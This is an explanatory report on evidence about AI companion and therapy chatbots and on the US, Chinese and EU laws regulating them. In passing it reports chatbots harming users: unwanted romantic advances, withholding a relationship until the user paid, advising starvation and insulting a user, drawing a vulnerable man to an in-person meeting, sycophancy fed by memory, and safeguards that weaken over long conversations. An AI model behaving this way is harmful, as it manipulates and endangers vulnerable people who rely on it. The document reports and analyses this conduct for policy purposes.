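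On this evidence, talking to a companion can make a lonely evening better, but it is doubtful that it makes the next month better. The short-term relief is still worth something to a person who is awake at 2 a.m. with no fellow student to text, and it would be odd to demand lasting benefits from a chatbot when a good film doesn't provide them either. The young people in the Gallup survey who scrolled through their phones when lonely rated it about as helpful as spending time with someone in person, which is a reason for some caution about what people say helps them.

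### OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated the share of ChatGPT users who show certain signs of trouble in a given week. The last column multiplies each share by 800 million weekly users, a figure that HTWorld's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms* (2025) attributes to Sam Altman.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
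|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1,200,000 |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1,200,000 |

OpenAI made these estimates by writing detailed definitions of each problem, having outside mental health experts review them, and using a detection system to flag conversations that fitted. It called the results an initial analysis and warned that they might change materially as its methods improved. The rows can't be added together, because one person can show several signs. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published newer estimates.

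The figure in the first row is 0.0015 × 800,000,000 = 1,200,000. There are two reasons why such a number isn't a count of ChatGPT's victims, though people often quote it as one.

The first is false alarms. OpenAI says it has to accept some of these to catch a useful share of real cases, and when a problem is rare, even a small error rate can greatly inflate the count. Suppose that 0.1 percent of users, or 800,000 people, really show signs of suicidal planning, and the system finds 80 percent of them, or 640,000. If it also wrongly flags 0.07 percent of everyone else, it adds about 560,000, and the total is again 1.2 million. Nearly half of those flagged would be in no danger, such as novelists or students writing about *Hamlet*. The system also misses people who are in danger but give no sign of it, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how these errors compare in size.

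The second reason is that even a perfect count wouldn't show whether ChatGPT made things better or worse for these people. As with psychosis, many of them would probably have been in trouble even if they had never used it. The estimate would be 1.2 million whether ChatGPT led 10,000 of them to call a relative and left 1,000 worse off, or helped 1,000 and harmed 10,000.

With this many people, a lot depends on ChatGPT's replies. If it answered just one in 100 of these people badly, that would be 12,000 people in a week.

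Emotional attachment is a little different, because people can't become attached to ChatGPT without using it. But OpenAI defines it fairly strictly, looking for signs such as an exclusive attachment that comes at the expense of the user's relationships, well-being or obligations. This is probably one reason its figure of 0.15 percent is so far below that of Kirk and colleagues, who used a looser measure and saw signs of dependency in 23 percent of participants.

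### Who fares worse

Isolation may affect whether users are helped or harmed, but the evidence is mixed. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026), drawing on earlier studies, describes companions as highly useful for isolated people, but also concludes that heavy, dependent use can make loneliness worse, particularly for users who lack strong human support. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* cites structured mental health programmes that most clearly benefited people who were lonelier or had less support. The kind of use may explain the difference. A programme with exercises and a final session may give isolated people something they can use in their daily lives, while an open-ended companion may become a substitute for those lives. This explanation is plausible, but testing it would require randomly assigning isolated people to one or the other.

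The OpenAI and MIT trial gives some evidence that outcomes vary with attachment style, a person's habitual way of relating to those they are close to. Fang and colleagues found that people who tend to attach strongly to others were lonelier at the end of the trial, as were people who avoid their own emotions. Participants who had used companion chatbots before, trusted the chatbot more or felt more socially attracted to it were more dependent on it and had more problematic use.

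These results came from exploratory analyses, in which researchers look through many possible links. If someone tests 20 traits against four outcomes, about four of the 80 tests will look significant at the usual 5 percent threshold even if no trait matters. The findings on trust also leave the direction of cause unclear, because trusting a chatbot may make people depend on it, but people who depend on a chatbot also have a motive to trust it. The results are reasonable hypotheses for the next trial to test, but they are too weak to justify telling an anxious person that a chatbot will make them lonely.

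Older participants in the trial were more likely to become emotionally dependent, the opposite of what the news coverage would suggest. But all the participants were adults, so the result can't be applied to children. There is a good case for treating children as more vulnerable, based on general knowledge of how they develop, surveys and individual tragedies, but it doesn't quantify the added risk. Digital Wellness Lab's *How Teens in the U.S., Brazil, and France Use AI Chatbots*, based on a survey of nearly 2,850 teenagers in late 2025, singles out boys and daily users as needing support because they use AI in more personal and emotional ways. AIBM reports that about a third of men aged 18 to 30 have tried a romantic AI companion. Both findings are about who uses chatbots intimately and don't measure harm.

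Existing illness has the strongest rationale of any predictor of harm, though probably the least statistical evidence. Many of the people in the lawsuits and psychiatrists' case reports were already ill, but treatment trials have mostly excluded the sickest patients, so the size of the risk is unknown.

*The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026) offers a way to connect these traits. Based on interviews with 30 people in romantic relationships with AI companions, it concludes that the same system intensifies whatever emotional state a user brings to it, whether cheerfulness or despair, with good, neutral or bad results. This fits the experiments in which chatbots mirrored their users, but 30 interviews can't show how often it happens. Amplification also doesn't explain cases where the chatbot introduced the problem, such as Replika's unwanted advances.

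Screening for these traits would also be difficult in practice. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,506 popular posts from a Reddit forum for people with AI partners and found that many relationships had begun by accident while someone was using a chatbot for another purpose. A woman who opens ChatGPT to fix a spreadsheet would find a questionnaire about loneliness absurd, and she might answer it quite differently four months later.

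### Why a good average can hide severe harm

Suppose 1,000 people use a companion for a month, and researchers measure loneliness on a 100-point scale. For 990 of them it falls by 2 points. For the other ten it rises by 50. The average change is

(990 × (−2) + 10 × 50) / 1,000 = −1.48

A paper could truthfully report that the companion reduced loneliness, and 99 percent of users could recommend it, even if ten users got much worse, because those ten would barely affect the result. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by also reporting how many people got much worse, which takes no extra work.

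Use is just as uneven. OpenAI says the average teenager uses ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day and fewer than 2 percent of teenagers use it for more than three hours straight, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). That could still mean almost 20,000 teenagers in every million.

Reporting individual results won't help with the rarest harms, which trials as small as those of therapy chatbots usually miss. Imagine that one person in 10,000 attempts suicide in a given month, and that a badly designed chatbot doubles this to two. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, a trial would need roughly this many people in each group:

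n = 7.84 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 0.0001 and 0.0002, and 7.84 is a constant set by the usual statistical standards. The trial would need about 235,000 people with the chatbot and as many without it, while the OpenAI and MIT trial had 981 in total. Yet among ten million users, the same doubling would mean 1,000 extra attempts every month.

Users' own accounts are more plentiful than trials, but the people most badly harmed are the least likely to appear in them. In the forum posts that Pataranutaporn and colleagues studied, many users reported a benefit to their lives and few reported harm, though some admitted to emotional dependence. These were the posts that a community of enthusiasts had voted to the top. Someone whose companion had wrecked their marriage might not post there, and someone who had died could not. Lawsuits have the opposite bias, because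 people sue when they believe they have been harmed.

The companies are in the best position to produce better evidence. When OpenAI has a model it believes is safer, it could give it to a randomly chosen tenth of users a few weeks before everyone else, and compare how many people in each group later show signs of crisis or exclusive attachment. With 800 million users, the trial would compare 80 million people with 720 million. The detection system would still raise false alarms, but it would be the same for both groups, so a difference between them would be much easier to interpret than the figure of 1.2 million.

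## Laws on companion and therapy chatbots

Companies know far more than anyone else about how often their users are in crisis. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, will require them to publish a little of this information from July 2027. Twelve states had passed laws on AI companions by September 2026, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). Nine of the twelve take effect in 2027. At least eight states have separate laws on mental health chatbots.

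### California's SB 243

SB 243 applies to anyone who offers a companion chatbot platform to users in California. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. The definition depends on what the chatbot can do rather than how it is marketed. Replika clearly qualifies, and Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect the definition to cover some general-purpose chatbots too. The exceptions are narrow. A video game character, for instance, is exempt only if it can't discuss mental health, self-harm, sex or anything else outside the game.

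If a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot was human, the operator must give clear notice that it isn't. This rule might not have protected Thongbue Wongbandue, a cognitively impaired man who set out to meet Meta's chatbot Big sis Billie. Meta could have argued that the AI notice at the start of the chat was enough for a reasonable person. Washington's law will be stronger on this point because it will require companies to prevent chatbots from expressly telling any user that they are human.

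SB 243 also bars a chatbot from talking to users of any age unless its operator has a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content and publishes details of it. When a user expresses suicidal thoughts, the chatbot must refer them to a crisis service such as a hotline. Referrals are easy to provide and check, but OpenAI says ChatGPT referred Adam Raine to help more than 100 times. SB 243 doesn't specify what else should happen if a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral, while Oregon's law requires "additional intervention" based on clinical best practice.

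Operators must also protect users they know are minors. They must disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. The last duty doesn't clearly cover sexual role-play in text. These duties apply only when the operator knows the user is a minor, which gives companies some reason not to ask users their age.

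The annual report goes to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will post the data online. Operators must report how many crisis referrals they made in the previous year and describe their protocols. The count will be hard to interpret. If referrals double, users may be in worse trouble, or the company may have improved its detection software or doubled its customers. Operators don't have to estimate how many people in danger they missed.

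Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. A family can sue without waiting for the state to act, but it must show that the violation caused the injury. That could be difficult if the chatbot gave the required referral and then said something harmful.

### Adam's Law

In September 2026 California replaced the clause on minors with a much longer set of rules named after Adam Raine. OpenAI, which his parents are suing, supported the new law, as Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*.

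*SB 1119*, reproduced by GovBuddy (2026), requires chatbot operators to determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. By default, children will get no more than one hour per session and two hours a day, with no push notifications and, in general, no memory of earlier conversations. Only a parent can change these settings. If an operator finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide, it must either give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line or notify a linked parent, unless notifying the parent would put the child at risk of serious harm.

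Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to be conscious, flattering the child excessively or discouraging breaks. The chatbot must not ask for purchases as a condition of keeping the relationship. That rule would cover the companion that blocked its user during arguments until she paid for more messages.

California's old duties to minors seem to lapse on 1 January 2027, while most of the new ones start on 1 July. For those six months, children in the state would have fewer specific protections than they have now, though the crisis protocol for all users would remain.

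Large operators will need an independent audit by 2029 and another every two years. Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. This spares small companies a considerable expense, but the exemption probably covers most dedicated companion apps. Auditors may therefore examine ChatGPT and Meta's characters long before they examine a new companion app like Character.AI.

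### New York's two laws

AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025) contains the state's first companion law, which is much shorter than California's. The New York law covers only systems designed to simulate a sustained relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotions and carrying on a dialogue about personal matters. It exempts products designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help, so OpenAI would have a better chance of arguing that the law doesn't cover ChatGPT.

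Companies must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to help. They must also tell all users that they aren't talking to a human, both at the start of a conversation (at most once a day) and every three hours as it continues. California requires a notice only if a reasonable person would be fooled, so this rule is more useful for someone like Wongbandue. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

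The second law, signed on 28 October 2026, takes effect in January 2027 and goes much further. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) bars operators from offering minors twelve "unsafe" features, including flattery, personal opinions, encouragement to keep secrets, and any suggestion that the chatbot has a personal or professional relationship with the user. The law covers nearly any generative chatbot that can hold a conversation, and penalties reach $25,000 per violation.

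One item prohibits using what a minor said about their health or personal life in an earlier session or more than 12 hours earlier. This should reduce the sycophancy that memory profiles caused in experiments. But taken literally, it would also forbid OpenAI's safety summaries, which carry warning signs of suicide from one conversation to the next. California's definition of memory exempts information needed to keep a child safe. New York's attorney general can issue regulations and could perhaps fix this problem in New York.

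Jim Steyer, who founded Common Sense Media, called New York's ban on "unsafe" chatbot behaviour with children the strongest children's AI safety bill in the country, according to Broadband Breakfast's *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026). Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum pointed out that several of its categories are broad or undefined, so it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins. For example, a chatbot's saying "That was a good question" might count as flattery.

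### Illinois, Nevada and Utah on AI therapy

The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054* prohibits anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists can use AI to schedule appointments, handle billing, keep notes, find referrals and analyse anonymised data. If they record or transcribe a session for such purposes, the client must consent in writing. They can't let AI talk to clients therapeutically, detect clients' emotions or make decisions about treatment. AI can draft a treatment plan only if the therapist reviews and approves it. The maximum penalty is $10,000 per violation.

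The Act exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help materials that don't purport to be therapy, but it has no exemption for chatbots that clinicians supervise. Therabot therefore seems to be prohibited as a service in Illinois, even though its staff read every message. ChatGPT can have much the same conversation without human monitoring, as long as OpenAI doesn't offer it as therapy.

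Nevada's ban has a similar gap. The Nevada Legislature's *AB406* forbids companies to supply AI only if it is "specifically programmed" to do what would count as professional mental health care if a person did it. Companies also can't present a chatbot, or an avatar of one, as a therapist or doctor, which would rule out Character.AI's "licensed CBT therapist". Public schools can't use AI to do a counsellor's work on students' mental health, but they can still use it to schedule appointments, as Adams (2025) explains in *Does Nevada ban AI therapists?*. The law took effect in July 2025, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Nevada Passes Law Limiting AI Use for Mental and Behavioral Healthcare* (2025).

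Utah allows mental health chatbots but regulates how companies offer them. Companies must tell users that the chatbot is AI before giving them access (Utah Legislature, 2025). They can't sell identifiable health information, and they must disclose any advertising during a conversation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check* describes an incentive to do more. A company has a legal defence if it keeps proper records and has a policy covering licensed professionals' role in developing the chatbot and regular testing of its performance.

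Utah's approach is the best suited to failures like Tessa's, because regular testing might have caught the diet advice before Sharon Maxwell did. But Utah treats testing as a legal defence and doesn't require it before release. A company could also test regularly and still ask the chatbot the wrong questions.

### Federal agencies and Congress

In 2025, the Federal Trade Commission questioned Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI about their chatbots. It asked how they make money from engagement and how they test for harm before and after release. The companies have to answer, but the inquiry doesn't set any rules for the chatbots.

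When advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) met in November 2025 to discuss generative AI devices for mental health, the agency had authorised none. This matters for Adam's Law, which will allow a chatbot to diagnose or treat a child in California only if it is designed for that and the FDA regulates it as a medical device. A "wellness" app that avoids FDA regulation by making modest claims would therefore not be allowed to treat children there.

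The GUARD Act, which senators introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to verify every user's age. It would also require chatbots to disclose every 30 minutes that they aren't human. Broadband Breakfast reports that a year later Congress had still done little to regulate AI, and President Trump had warned states not to regulate it.

### China and the European Union

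China's internet regulator published draft rules in December 2025 for AI that imitates human personality and interacts with users emotionally. The draft called for a reminder to pause after two hours of continuous use. If a user explicitly threatened suicide, a human employee would have to take over the conversation and contact a guardian or emergency contact. No American state law described here requires a human to step in. Human intervention would probably help some users a great deal, but it would also mean that strangers read their most private messages.

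The European Union's AI Act has no chapter on companions, but its transparency rules require companies to tell people they are dealing with AI unless that is obvious. The Act also bans systems that distort someone's behaviour through manipulative techniques, or by exploiting vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation, in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The ban might cover a companion that urges a lonely pensioner not to log off, but a regulator would have to show both the distortion and the actual or likely harm. Italy acted against Replika under data protection law instead.

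### Which risks the duties address

| Duty | Where | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose that the chatbot is AI | All 12 companion laws | Harm to users who mistake it for a person |
| Refer people in crisis to help | All 12 companion laws | Harm to vulnerable users |
| Limit the use of minors' earlier conversations | New York and California, from 2027 | Relational drift |
| Avoid flattering minors or claiming a special relationship | New York and California, from 2027 | Overfamiliarity and emotional dependence |
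| Limit minors' time | California, from July 2027 | Emotional dependence and relational drift |
| Keep AI from acting as a therapist | Illinois and Nevada | Harm to vulnerable users |

These laws address offensive output the least. California's list of 14 things a chatbot shouldn't do to a child includes excessive praise but not insults. The advice to starve alleged in Kentucky's complaint would fall under the rule on disordered eating, but calling the user "a whale" might not break any specific rule.

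California will require companies to assess a new chatbot's risks before releasing it. The assessment must consider severe emotional harm, so it could still cover insults. But the standard is harm to "a reasonable child", and a remark about weight that most 15-year-olds would ignore could be dangerous to one with anorexia, who most needs the protection.

Lawmakers were responding mainly to deaths, which may explain why they did not ban insults. Such a ban would also be hard to defend under the First Amendment.

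### Testing over long conversations

None of the California, New York or Illinois laws expressly requires a company to test its chatbot over long conversations. This is a serious gap, given that OpenAI has admitted its safeguards can degrade as a conversation gets longer.

Adam's Law comes closest to requiring companies to test long conversations. A company that wants to give 16- and 17-year-olds memory by default must have "effective guardrails" against the degradation of its safety measures. These could include limits on long conversations, or controls that stop memory from reviving risky topics. Without testing long conversations, a company would find it hard to show that such guardrails work. But the general risk assessment lets the company choose its method, as long as it describes its evaluations and justifies any decision to rely only on public benchmarks. A company could send its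 chatbot 10,000 separate messages about self-harm and honestly report that it passed nearly all of them, without having tested a long conversation.

New York also lets the company choose the method, but its ban covers unsafe features "at any point" in an interaction. A chatbot that behaves sensibly for 300 messages and then tells a girl it loves her would break the law. The threat of a penalty gives the company a reason to check how its chatbot behaves late in a long conversation. Regulators could require this directly by making companies ask the same test questions at the start of a conversation, after several hundred messages, and after the chatbot has stored notes for a month.

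### Do reminders help?

A reminder that a chatbot isn't human can correct users who believe it is, but it does little for users like Sewell Setzer, who probably knew he was talking to a chatbot.

Reminders that a companion is not human could also hurt some users. For example, a widower might talk to a companion at night because nobody else is awake. If he already knows it is a chatbot, a banner every three hours would mainly remind him that he is alone. Other users may find it a relief to be reminded that no human is listening. Researchers could test this fairly easily by randomly assigning users to different reminders and measuring their distress as well as their beliefs about the chatbot.

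A reminder every three hours is weak protection. OpenAI says very few teenagers use ChatGPT for that long without stopping, so most would never see it. Those who would see it may need it most, but even Adam Raine might have missed it if he had split his daily use into several sessions. California's one-hour daily limit for children will reach more of them and doesn't depend on a notice persuading them to stop. A teenager can still switch to another company's chatbot, because the limit applies to each operator separately.

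### Age checks and privacy

Asking for a date of birth isn't enough, because a child can lie and neither state will accept an unsupported claim to be an adult. In California, phones and app stores will send the user's age bracket to the app. For web browser users, Eichen and Leong expect companies to follow proposed regulations that allow facial age estimation, government identification, or cryptographic methods that confirm whether someone is a minor without revealing anything else.

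All of these age checks make mistakes. If a tenth of Character.AI's 21 million American accounts belonged to minors and a check got 5 percent of each age group wrong, 105,000 minors would get the adult version and about 945,000 adults would get the children's one. The adults could correct this by showing identification, but a company would then hold their identity documents as well as their private conversations. In 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers may have obtained identity documents from about 70,000 users, which a contractor had held for age appeals.

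New York's law reduces the privacy risk of age checks by requiring companies to delete the data immediately, with limited exceptions, and to offer at least one method that needs no government identification or keeps the user anonymous. A phone's age signal also reveals less than a passport, but it will be wrong if the account lists the wrong age. An age check seems justified on balance for a sexual or romantic companion. It is harder to justify for a general-purpose assistant, unless the check is anonymous, because hundreds of millions of adults use such assistants for ordinary work.

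### Do therapy bans take help away?

The Reason Foundation's *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* argues that Nevada could prematurely deny its residents a safe and effective treatment. Therabot's trial provides some evidence that chatbot therapy is effective but less evidence that it is safe, because clinicians were reading the chatbot's messages.

The bans may affect which chatbot people use more than whether they use one. A depressed man in rural Nevada can't sign up for a purpose-built therapy chatbot, but he can open ChatGPT, and the ChatMind trial suggests that ChatGPT may help him nearly as much on an average day. He loses any safeguards that a good therapy product would have, though, and the state loses the chance to inspect that product. A better rule would have banned unsupervised therapy chatbots and allowed ones that clinicians monitor.

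### Free speech and innovation

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that one of California's 2025 chatbot bills was too broad and would invite First Amendment lawsuits, ArcaMax reports. New York's new law is more open to this objection. It forbids a chatbot from suggesting to a minor that the chatbot is a fictional human character. Read literally, this would stop a chatbot from playing Juliet for a 16-year-old studying *Romeo and Juliet*. The law's ban on personal opinions also restricts what a chatbot can express.

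Supporters can reply that these laws regulate a product's design. They can also cite the Garcia case, in which the judge declined, at an early stage, to treat a chatbot's output as speech. This reply is strongest for rules on time limits, notifications and memory, which apply whatever the chatbot says, and weakest for rules on flattery and opinions. The California and New York laws all provide that if a court strikes down one part, the rest survives, so a successful challenge to the flattery rule would not necessarily end the crisis protocols.

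The federal government may also bring such challenges. Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety* describes an executive order that directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws on free speech and interstate commerce grounds. The order can't override state laws, though an act of Congress could.

The innovation objection has already stopped one bill. On the day he signed SB 243, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harmful conduct. He thought the bill might amount to a ban on children's use of chatbots, according to DLA Piper (2025). Tech Policy Press' *Newsom Sides With Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* reports that TechNet, a trade group whose members include Meta and OpenAI, had a similar worry about children's access to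 learning tools and crisis help.

They had a point, because a language model can produce almost any sentence, and hardly any developer could promise that its chatbot couldn't produce a harmful one. Connecticut has nevertheless passed a law along these lines. The "reasonable measures" requirement in Adam's Law is easier to comply with, but a court will have to decide which measures are reasonable, probably after a child has been hurt.

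State legislators introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026), and state laws already differ on who counts as a companion's maker and what the maker owes its users. OpenAI can afford lawyers in every state, but a startup with a cautious, well-tested companion for isolated old people may not be able to. A single federal standard would help such a startup, provided the standard wasn't just the weakest of the state laws.
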